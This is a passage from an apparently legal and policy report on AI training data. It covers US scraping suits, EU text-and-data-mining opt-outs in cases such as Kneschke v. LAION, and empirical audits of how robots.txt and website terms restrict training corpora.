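The creators have won several rulings on the same question. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Snap must face their claims (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). In early October another California judge rejected ByteDance's argument that the creators had no standing to sue, finding that they had plausibly alleged harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A week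 later the suit against Apple survived as well (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026), and a New York judge refused to dismiss the Runway case (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). A hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is scheduled for 17 December (Ted Entertainment, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

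These rulings let the claims proceed but do not establish that the cipher is an access control. Reports sometimes miss this distinction. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* said the judge in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a January 2026 dispute between two YouTubers, had found that the cipher qualifies as one. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* says more cautiously that the court accepted the allegations as sufficient.

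*Cordova* shows that the theory could also affect people who make commentary videos. The defendant had allegedly downloaded another person's clips to comment on them. In 2017, h3h3 Productions won a ruling that one of its commentary videos was fair use. Under the theory its owner now advances against AI companies, a commentator could win on fair use and still owe damages for how she obtained the clips.

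### Why YouTube has not brought these cases

Google does not appear to have explained why it has left these suits to creators, but it has several reasons for caution.

The creators own the copyrights, so they can say that YouTube's cipher operates with their authority. Google's suit against SerpApi failed at first because Google had not shown it had that authority. Google could instead sue for breach of contract, but it would face the preemption argument that defeated X. YouTube's terms also give both sides only a year to sue, so a contract claim over older scraping might be too late.

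Suing OpenAI or Meta to enforce YouTube's ban could also harm Google in other disputes. The Commission is investigating whether the ban harms rival developers, and a suit would give it a clear example of such harm. Google also collects public web pages to train its own models, so if it won a broad ruling against scrapers, other websites could use that ruling against Google.

Google may benefit from the creators' suits without joining them. If the creators win, a developer that downloads from YouTube without permission will face damages even if its training is fair use. Google would keep its licence from every uploader, while its rivals would have to use the third-party setting, negotiate with YouTube or collect files from creators one at a time.

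If the allegations are true, however, large AI companies got the videos despite the ban, which would complicate the Commission's case that Google's privileged access put them at a disadvantage. The Commission could reply that companies that copied videos unlawfully may have to pay for them later, and that more cautious rivals never got them.

### A duty to share search data

In July 2026 the Commission took a different approach to Google's search data, ordering the company to start sharing it with rivals in January 2027, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to share search data, open Android to AI rivals* (2026). The duty comes from the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse of dominance.

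The act covers data on what people search for, which results Google shows them, how it ranks those results and which ones people click. A rival could use this data to learn, for example, which pages satisfy people who search for "leak behind tiles". The right belongs to companies that provide search engines. An AI company whose chatbot searches the web could reasonably claim to qualify, but one that only wants material for a training corpus probably does not.

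The table compares this duty with the permission that creators can give on YouTube.

| | YouTube's third-party setting | Search data under the Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival receives | Videos | Records of searches, results and clicks |
| Who can refuse | The creator, other rights holders and YouTube | Google cannot refuse a company that qualifies |
| Price and conditions | YouTube arranges no payment; the creator chooses the companies | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory |
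| Protection for individuals | Off unless the creator turns it on | Google must anonymise personal data |

A company that gets data under the owner's terms can lose access when the owner changes those terms, as app developers learned when Reddit began charging for its API. Google cannot remove a statutory duty by changing its terms, although it can still argue over price, technical details and who qualifies.

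Google has warned that sharing search data endangers privacy. Its objection protects its own lead, but the risk is real. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users after replacing their names with numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. Ana could be just as easy to find if she had looked up her own street, a plumbing supplier and a rare illness. Removing unusual searches would reduce the risk, but those are the searches on which a small competitor has the least data.

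The people who typed the searches have no setting like the one YouTube offers creators, so their protection depends on how well Google anonymises the data. Anonymisation would do little to protect creators if the Commission imposed a similar duty on YouTube. Google can separate a search from the searcher's name, but it could not remove Ana's face, voice and authorship from her video and still give a rival anything worth training on.

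## The European opt-out from data mining, and whether terms can exercise it

Copyright law can strengthen a platform's scraping ban in the European Union, whereas in the United States it mostly threatens such bans, because a judge may find that they conflict with it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in content, but rights holders can opt out of most of this copying. A valid opt-out binds everyone, including scrapers that never agreed to the website's terms, so it matters whether a sentence in those terms counts as a valid opt-out.

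### What the directive allows

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and under Article 7 a contract term that contradicts Article 3 is unenforceable.

Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial ones, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. But this exception does not apply if rights holders have expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content on the open web. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) describe this as a power to "contract-out" of the exception. Article 7 does not prevent contracts from overriding Article 4.

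Suppose a university laboratory and a start-up both want to copy Ana's post about the leak behind the tiled wall. If Tradetalk's website carries a valid reservation, only the start-up needs permission under copyright law. Without a reservation, both may copy the post.

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe content that is freely available online as lawfully accessible. This makes it difficult for a platform to argue that a scraper lacks lawful access to a page if it breaks the platform's terms. That argument would also let Tradetalk shut out the university by adding a line to its terms, which Article 7 is meant to prevent.

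### Whether software can read a sentence

The recitals, reproduced by the web standards body W3C, also give "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" as examples of machine-readable means. The drafters evidently thought terms could contain a valid reservation, but they did not say whether ordinary prose was enough.

The best-known case on this question concerns a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke. He offered his work through a stock photo agency whose terms barred automated programs from accessing its site for any purpose, including scraping. In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded the picture from that site while building a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, LAION needed the picture because it used a trained model to check whether each description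 matched its image. The published dataset contained links to the images, not copies of them.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. The court relied on the research exception, holding that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even if companies later used the dataset to make money. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) provides an English translation of the judgment.

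The court did not have to decide whether Article 4 also applied, but doubted it, because the agency's sentence was probably a valid reservation. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, the court reasoned that AI systems can now interpret text written for people. The judges thought it contradictory to let developers build ever better language models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to find out who had objected.

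Hamburg's higher regional court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the sentence. It held that LAION could rely on both exceptions because the agency's reservation was not machine-readable. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that the court drew on the German legislature's explanation that the requirement exists so that mining can run automatically. A program must therefore be able to act on the reservation without a person interpreting it.

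Kneschke also had to prove that software could have read the reservation when LAION copied the picture in late 2021, and the court found that he had not. ChatGPT came out a year later, and a photographer suing over a picture that a company copied in 2026 would have better evidence, so the ruling leaves some room for a different answer. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reads the ruling more firmly, as a holding that natural language in terms of service is not enough to reserve rights.

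Danish courts have disagreed in a similar way. BoligPortal, a rental housing site, accused the data company ReData of scraping its listings. BoligPortal's data and privacy policy, linked at the bottom of its front page, prohibited scraping and text and data mining. In 2025 a Danish court accepted this as a valid reservation because the policy was part of the site's HTML code, which people and machines can read (HLC). That test is too easy to pass, since every sentence on a web page is in its HTML.

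The Eastern High Court reversed the decision on 12 May 2026. According to HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court held that the automated processes typically used in scraping must be able to recognise the reservation and therefore leave the content alone. A further appeal is pending.

One weakness of the High Court's test is that it depends on what scrapers typically do. If they all choose software that ignores prose, prose never counts as machine-readable, however easily a language model could understand it. Cost is no longer a very good reason to ignore prose terms. If a model can read one website's terms for a tenth of a cent, checking ten million sites would cost $10,000, which is little for a company that trains large models, though it might matter to a volunteer group.

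Ambiguity is a better reason to require a code. Reddit's terms distinguish crawling from scraping without explaining the difference, so two language models might produce different answers about whether a developer may copy a page. The agency's clause in *LAION* banned bots for any purpose. Read literally, it would keep out the search engines that bring the agency customers. A developer that misread such a clause would infringe copyright. A standard signal reduces that risk, and a website can add one with very little effort.

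### A robots.txt file that named other bots

A website can also use a machine-readable format and still fail to reserve its rights. The Dutch case *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* was about HowardsHome, a commercial service that sent its customers alerts about Dutch news. According to TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright*, HowardsHome processed up to 30,000 links a day from publishers' RSS feeds, which are lists of new articles that software can read.

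Three news publishers sued HowardsHome, arguing that they had opted out of data mining through their robots.txt files. Wolters Kluwer's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome* reports that two of them, DPG Media and Mediahuis, together had more than 90 per cent of the Dutch market for commercial online news. The publishers' files excluded only certain named AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and did not name HowardsHome's. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this was not a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome. The publishers have appealed, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS.

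The ruling makes sense if a reservation has to be express, since blocking some crawlers by name does not expressly block any others. But it leaves websites with the tedious job of keeping their lists up to date. If Tradetalk blocks every AI crawler it knows about and a new one appears the next day, the new one may mine the forum until somebody updates the file. Blocking all bots would solve the problem but also remove Tradetalk from search results.

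### Who may make the reservation

The directive gives rights holders the right to opt out. Ana owns the copyright in her post, and Tradetalk has only a non-exclusive licence, so it is not obvious that Tradetalk can opt out for her.

Both courts in *LAION* allowed an intermediary to make the reservation. The first court regarded the photo agency as a rights holder that could do so. The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, reasoned that Kneschke had used the agency to exploit his pictures, so its reservation counted as his, according to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*. He could have relied on the reservation if it had been machine-readable.

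A forum is in a weaker position than a photo agency. Kneschke wanted the agency to control his pictures because it earned him money, and he asserted its reservation in court himself. Bird & Bird point out that the ruling does not settle what happens when an intermediary's policy conflicts with the author's wishes. Ana might be happy for any plumber's chatbot to learn from her advice, while Tradetalk wants to stop outsiders from collecting it so that it can sell data licences.

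Tradetalk could try to remove the doubt by changing its user agreement. GEMA, the German music rights society, did something similar in May 2022, when it amended its contract with members at their meeting to gain the power to declare reservations. Its 2023 rates for online music also require licensees to declare a reservation, according to the Munich judgment in GEMA's suit against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). GEMA's members are songwriters and publishers who joined it to manage their rights, whereas Ana would probably give Tradetalk the same power by clicking through a signup page.

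Even then, the infringement claim would generally belong to Ana rather than Tradetalk, as it would in the United States. Tradetalk's reservation could remove a scraper's defence, so Tradetalk might decide whether copiers need permission.

Ana has less power over the reservation than Tradetalk does, because she cannot edit the platform's robots.txt file. If she wants to opt out and Tradetalk does not, she could write "no AI training" under her post, but on the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning a scraper may ignore it.

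Some platforms also have their own right under EU law, which protects the maker of a database for 15 years if collecting, checking or presenting its contents took a substantial investment. The right covers extraction of a substantial part of the database, and Article 4 allows the maker to reserve it. BoligPortal relied on this right, so it did not need to own each listing. An American company such as Reddit could not easily do the same, because the right is for makers based in the EU.

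### Ryanair and the contract over unprotected data

A platform whose reservation fails can still sue for breach of contract if the scraper accepted its terms. In the leading European case, PR Aviation ran a website where people could compare and book cheap flights, and it took some of its data from Ryanair's site. Ryanair's site required visitors to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes without a written licence. SCL's *The CJEU Takes Flight* reproduces the clause.

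Ryanair sued PR Aviation in the Netherlands for breach of contract and infringement of copyright and the database right, and lost in two courts (Wolters Kluwer's *Ryanair Ltd v. PR Aviation BV*). The EU's Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that no contract can take away. The Dutch Supreme Court asked whether people also have those rights when they use a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects.

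In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Database Directive does not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right. The Directive therefore does not stop the owner of such a database from restricting its use by contract. National law still determines whether the contract is valid.

The odd result is that a company with no intellectual property right in its data can have more freedom to restrict users by contract than a company that has one. This is nearly the opposite of the American ruling against X. Judge Alsup thought a contract was more objectionable when it restricted the use of facts that copyright law leaves free, whereas the European court treated the lack of protection as a reason not to apply the directive's limits on contracts.

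*Ryanair* does not settle what happens to Ana's post, because copyright protects her post, unlike the data in that case. But Article 7 of the 2019 directive also suggests that terms can restrict mining, since it overrides contracts that restrict mining by research bodies but not contracts that restrict mining by anyone else. The machine-readable requirement would still have a purpose, because it helps every developer that never agreed to the terms.

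The table applies these rules to Tradetalk, assuming that the Hamburg appeal court is right about prose and that national law enforces the contract.

| Who copies Ana's post for mining | Tradetalk's terms forbid it in prose only | Tradetalk also has a machine-readable reservation |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory doing scientific research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Company that never accepted the terms | Allowed | Infringes copyright without permission |
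| Company that accepted the terms when it opened an account | Faces Tradetalk's contract claim | Faces Ana's copyright claim and Tradetalk's contract claim |

The exceptions allow the laboratory to copy and mine the post, but they do not clearly allow it to publish the text for others to use. LAION's dataset was a weaker test of this than a text corpus would be, because it linked to images rather than containing them. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the EU to let researchers share the datasets they mine, so that others can reproduce their results.

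### What AI developers have promised to obey

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell or release general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Someone who wants terms written in ordinary language to count as a reservation can argue that these technologies now include language models that can read such terms.

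The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies, published in final form on 10 July 2025, is less demanding. Open Future (2026), which campaigns for open access to knowledge, describes two commitments in the code's copyright chapter. Signatories agree to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and to respect other suitable machine-readable formats that come from standards bodies or from general agreement in an EU process. They do not commit to reading terms of service. A platform that wants the large developers to respect its refusal therefore has to put it in one of these formats, even if its terms already state it.

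The European Commission has been trying to agree on a list of machine-readable opt-out formats, and ran a consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 (CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*). *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency trade association CEPIC, reports that the consultation evaluated seven formats and found strong disagreement.

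De Champris (2026), who argues the technology industry's case in *Copyright & AI*, reports that a workshop on 2 June 2026 did not settle on a standard for the opt-out and that the Commission postponed the next workshop. He complains that the Commission left the industry's trade associations out of the workshops. In October, Creative Commons still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the opt-out's main problems.

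Part of the dispute is whether to attach a reservation to a website or to a work. A robots.txt file covers only the website it is on. If Ana posts her photograph of the leaking pipe on Tradetalk, which opts out, and a friend copies it to a blog that doesn't, a crawler visiting the blog will find no reservation. One inside the image file could stay with the photograph when it is copied. De Champris replies that people can alter such metadata, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. Those are serious problems, though an AI company also has an obvious interest in having fewer signals to check.

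The European Commission is studying a registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). If the registry were built, Ana could register her photograph once, without depending on Tradetalk or her friend to opt out for her. It would probably work better for photographs and songs than for a short comment that people quote and rephrase.

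In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a new robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training by 2027. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that a website could use a few lines to refuse AI training by all crawlers, without naming each one. This would have prevented the Dutch publishers' mistake.

The proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains the robots.txt standard. Cooper thinks it may become the usual method anyway because of the companies behind it. The proposal covers only training, so a publisher cannot use it to tell Google to show its pages in search results but keep them out of AI-written answers, the choice many publishers most want.

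### What the Court of Justice may decide

The EU's top court has not yet ruled on any of these questions. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, began when a Hungarian operator of news websites accused Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, urged the judges not to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles, and he did not think that training was an "online use" of a press publication, the use that the publisher's right covers. He still gave his view on the questions, but called part of it provisional. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Article 4 normally permits training on protected works, but that developers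 may not collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

That would help developers, because a Munich court had taken a narrower view in GEMA's case against OpenAI. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern, the court held in November 2025 that the German version of Article 4 covers the copies a developer makes while compiling training data, but not those it makes while training the model. Under that ruling, which is on appeal, a developer could need a licence even for works whose owners never opted out.

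Szpunar was less favourable to chatbots that fetch news articles live to answer a question. He advised the court that this can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). A forum like Tradetalk would not benefit, because those rights belong only to publishers of journalism.

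The Commission told Parliament that the Court of Justice would interpret Article 4 in this case, but the judges will not do so if they follow Szpunar's advice on the training questions. The Hungarian court also did not ask what form a reservation must take, so *LAION* is more likely to produce an answer about terms of service. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard *LAION* in September 2026, and *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that it was poised to refer the case to the Court of Justice, with questions about machine-readable opt-outs and research. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026). A referral would probably take more than a year to produce an answer, and the Commission, which is already reviewing the directive, could propose new wording before then.

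## What terms remove from open training corpora

A website can refuse AI training in its terms, its robots.txt file, or both. A refusal by a large news site or forum could remove far more text from a training corpus than one by a personal blog. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, published a large audit of both kinds of refusal.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 websites whose text appears in three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied web pages since 2008. The sample combined the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 in total because the lists overlapped, with 10,000 chosen at random from the ten million websites that appear in all three. The largest sources are mainly news sites, forums and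 encyclopaedias, while the random sample is mainly company sites, personal pages and blogs.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, supplied monthly versions of each site's robots.txt file and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. The researchers graded each robots.txt file by how much of the site it closed to the crawlers of Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and five AI developers. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the terms by whether they banned crawling, AI training, both or neither. Its accuracy was 0.89 on 100 sites the researchers had reviewed by hand.

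The audit's three best-known figures are shares of C4's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but each measures something different.

| Share of tokens | Which part of C4 | What counts as restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The whole corpus | Robots.txt closes the entire site to at least one of the AI or archive crawlers |
| 28% | The largest websites | The same |
| 45% | The whole corpus | The terms forbid crawling or AI training |

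Across the three corpora, the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers. The share restricted by terms of service is much less certain. A table in the paper gives 43.2 per cent, plus or minus 15.2 points, so the true share could be from 28 to 58 per cent.

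C4 still contains all of this text, which Common Crawl collected in April 2019. The figures estimate how much of it a developer would have had to remove in 2024 to comply with every site's restrictions at that time.

The figures from Longpre and colleagues also overstate how much text robots.txt closes to any one developer. Suppose Tradetalk, the plumbing forum, blocks only OpenAI's crawler. They would count all of its text as restricted, although Common Crawl could still copy every page. On C4's largest sites, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9 per cent of tokens, while blocks on Common Crawl covered 13.3 per cent and blocks on Meta 4.1 per cent.

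### Why the terms restrict so much more

A site's terms can forbid all scraping in one sentence, and many did so long before AI training was a common concern. Terms that specifically mention generative AI became common only in 2024. In robots.txt, a site that wants to stay in search results has to name each AI crawler it wants to block. Part of the gap between restrictions in terms and in robots.txt also comes from the counting method, which did not treat a robots.txt file that blocked half a site as a restriction.

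A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues put the share with terms against crawling but no robots.txt file at 35.1 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that almost all of C4's largest sites had a robots.txt file by 2024, so the figure may include sites whose files place no limits on AI crawlers. Another 20.3 per cent had no terms but did have a robots.txt file that blocked at least some crawlers.

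A developer that obeys robots.txt can still collect many pages whose terms forbid it. The legal consequences depend on whether the developer agreed to the terms and whether a court would enforce them. Some websites allow non-commercial use in their terms but block all crawlers in robots.txt, which shuts out academic researchers whom the terms would have let in.

Some of the contradictions are plain errors. About 4.5 per cent of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic told the researchers it did not use, but had not blocked its real crawler, ClaudeBot. The robots.txt files of these sites are weak evidence that they consented to Anthropic's crawling.

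### Audits since 2024

Later audits have focused on robots.txt, so the 2024 estimate for terms still seems to be the main one. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1 per cent of robots.txt files had only general rules for all crawlers. Among the sites that wrote rules for particular crawlers, 19.9 per cent named OpenAI's GPTBot, 14.7 per cent ClaudeBot and 8.8 per cent Meta's crawler. A site can name a crawler without blocking it, and the two audits sampled different websites, so these numbers can't show whether restrictions have grown. They suggest that websites still pay more attention to OpenAI than to its competitors.

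Some AI companies now run separate crawlers for training and for search, so a website can block one and allow the other. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examines how start-ups' websites treat the two kinds of crawler in robots.txt.

Even a careful website owner may be unable to make robots.txt match the site's terms. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, reports that more than a third of the crawler requests that could be classified came from bots with mixed uses, such as search and training together. Tradetalk can't keep such a bot from training on its posts without also losing the readers it brings. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been trying to separate search from AI answers, and Open Future's *Inside the battle for the future of the web* (2025) reports that this has been described as one of the thorniest issues the task force has faced.

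### Training a model without the sites that opted out

Losing 5 or even 45 per cent of a corpus matters only if it makes the model worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this by training models that differed only in their data. They made a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, by removing sites that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt as of January 2025, which cut 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained a model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

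On ten general tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8. The difference comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on everything scored 52.2 on it, and the other scored 57.5. Without Winogrande, the model trained on everything is slightly ahead, averaging 41.4 to the other's 41.1. These results suggest that the opt-outs made no measurable difference to general knowledge at this size.

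The researchers next removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut another 4 per cent of the tokens. The average barely changed, at 42.6, which the researchers attribute to other websites repeating the news. Documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article made up 0.354 per cent of the original corpus and 0.267 per cent of the filtered one. Three-quarters of the overlap had survived, much of it in articles that other sites had republished.

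This result is therefore more reassuring for developers than for publishers. Respecting opt-outs may do little harm to model performance partly because copies of much of the publishers' text remain in the corpus. A filter that also removed those copies would follow publishers' wishes more closely, but might reduce performance more.

However, the model that respected the opt-outs was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and more easily fooled by deliberately altered claims. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then on a final 100 billion with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.

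Restoring news sites or maths and science sites had no such consistent effect. But the blocked medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites, so the medical result may partly reflect the amount of text. The maths and science result is also weak evidence, because Fan and colleagues thought their models were too small to test reasoning in those subjects properly.

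### Apertus: the same rule at a larger scale

Several of the same researchers worked on Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues describe training versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

The Apertus researchers checked the robots.txt files of up to two million websites in January 2025 and applied the rules they found to pages from as far back as 2013. If Tradetalk first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, Apertus would exclude Ana's post even from a copy that Common Crawl had made years earlier with Tradetalk's permission. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The researchers treated a site as open if they could not find its robots.txt file.

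The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the larger Apertus model and three others. Like Apertus, OLMo 2 comes with its training data, but Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen do not.

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge | Coding and maths, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (3.3 for coding and maths) | 67.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
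| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 74.6 |

Apertus performed comparably to other models on general language and scored highest of all models tested on XCOPA, a multilingual test of cause and effect. It was well behind Llama and Qwen on factual knowledge and further behind on coding and maths.

The opt-outs are probably not the only reason Apertus did worse than other models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the others had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which improves coding and maths. They also suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, too low. Apertus devoted about 40 per cent of its training data to languages other than English, and its training method hid some tokens so that the model could not memorise whole passages. Nobody trained a second Apertus with the blocked sites included, so the effect of leaving them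 out is unknown. Apertus does show that a university consortium can respect opt-outs and still assemble 15 trillion tokens.

### The Common Pile: text that anyone may share

The absence of an opt-out is weak evidence of permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule, collecting only text in the public domain or licensed by its owner for anyone to use, change and share. They found about eight terabytes in 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers, computer code and Wikipedia.

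"The Common Pile v0.1" reports training two models called Comma on its corpus, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model outperformed models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests, and did particularly well on academic knowledge and coding. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models.

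Comma did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical tasks. Kandpal and colleagues note that training on text from personal blogs, tutorials and hobby sites helps with HellaSwag, and the Common Pile mostly lacks such text. Ana's account of tracing a leak behind a tiled wall resembles the missing text. People write a lot of this material but usually post it on platforms whose terms do not let others share it.

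Terms can also make text available for a corpus. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, allows anyone to redistribute its users' posts under a Creative Commons licence, so Kandpal and colleagues included them in the Common Pile. They used copies held at the Internet Archive to avoid crawling the site. Fan and colleagues, however, removed stackexchange.com, among other sites, for blocking AI crawlers. A carefully built corpus can therefore include or exclude the same post, depending on whether its builder follows the licence or the robots.txt file.

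The Common Pile v0.1 includes transcripts of over 1.1 million YouTube videos that their creators had released under a Creative Commons licence. The licence settles the copyright question but does not lift YouTube's own ban on automated collection, so the builders of a corpus could face a contract claim even if all its text is freely licensed.

### What small models can't show about the largest ones

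These projects are strong evidence that developers can train a useful model on permitted data, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone could match the largest commercial models of 2026 that way.

One obstacle is quantity. Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma, for reference, with Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 did better on most tests. They could not match that amount of training data with the Common Pile, where even the 2-trillion-token run repeated some sources up to 16 times. Their mixture was designed to use its smaller sources six times per trillion tokens, so training on 36 trillion tokens would mean repeating them more than 200 times, with less and less benefit from each repetition.

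It is also unclear how the effect of opt-outs on performance changes as models grow. Larger models memorise more, so they might lose more when rare facts disappear from the corpus. In Fan and colleagues' medical tests, the benefit of restoring blocked sites was clearer after training on 1.7 trillion tokens than on 100 billion. But on their broader set of factual questions, the gap seemed to shrink with longer training. The largest developers can also fill gaps with data licences and their own users' conversations, which an academic experiment does not reproduce. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on those developers' models because the developers keep their corpora secret.

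The most important gap is that there is still no good measurement of how much worse models would perform if everyone obeyed websites' terms. Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team followed robots.txt and lost 8 per cent of their English text. Longpre and colleagues' estimate suggests they would have lost more than five times as much if they had also dropped every site whose terms forbid crawling or AI training. The Common Pile comes closest to testing that stricter rule, but it also leaves out every site that never chose an open licence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the terms.

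Restrictions also affect how current a corpus is. A developer that honours the opt-outs of January 2025 can still have a decade of pages from sites that stayed open, but old pages won't cover last month's events. Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions would tilt corpora towards older material, and blocks on news sites make this worse. By April 2024, robots.txt fully restricted nearly 45 per cent of the news text from the largest sites, up from 3 per cent a year earlier.

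### The loss of shared archives

Most open developers rely on web archives that others have built instead of crawling the web themselves. Those archives have begun to lose access to websites.

Pushshift collected Reddit posts through Reddit's API and gave researchers a searchable copy. In May 2023, as Reddit prepared to charge for its data, it cut Pushshift off for breaking the API's terms. Reddit later restored the service only for approved moderators. Researchers kept the files they had already downloaded but could no longer get new posts from Pushshift.

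Common Crawl faces the same problem on a larger scale. Of the sites that blocked at least one of the crawlers in the 2024 audit, 83.4 per cent blocked Common Crawl, as many as blocked Anthropic. Their reason is understandable, since a company they have shut out can download their pages from Common Crawl's archive instead. But the archive also serves people outside commercial AI, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it. University groups often can't send out their own crawler or buy a licence when an archive closes, as a large developer can.

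The Internet Archive fared better, at 32.3 per cent, but that was before Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would limit the Wayback Machine to its home page. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its posts from the Wayback Machine. The digital rights group EFF argues that publishers and large technology companies are threatening the access that lets the Internet Archive preserve old web pages and journalists investigate discrimination.

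Research on consent depends on that access as well. Longpre and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to find out when websites changed their terms. Fan and colleagues used it to trace when the most affected sites began blocking AI crawlers, but had to leave out The Guardian because they could not reach its pages through the archive. If more sites become unreachable there, it will be harder to establish what a website's terms were on the day somebody copied it.

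### Why publishing a corpus invites claims

A user who suspects that a company has trained on her post usually has to sue before she can see the company's training data. If a developer publishes its training data, she can find her post more easily, and the developer has to defend republishing it as well as training on it.

A copyright owner may be able to get an open corpus taken down without going to court. American copyright law protects websites that host other people's files from liability if they promptly remove those files when a copyright owner complains. A notice costs little to send, and a host has little reason to defend a stranger's corpus. According to Kandpal and colleagues, such notices led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier open corpus that many researchers had used. A corpus on a company's private servers has no outside host to receive a notice.

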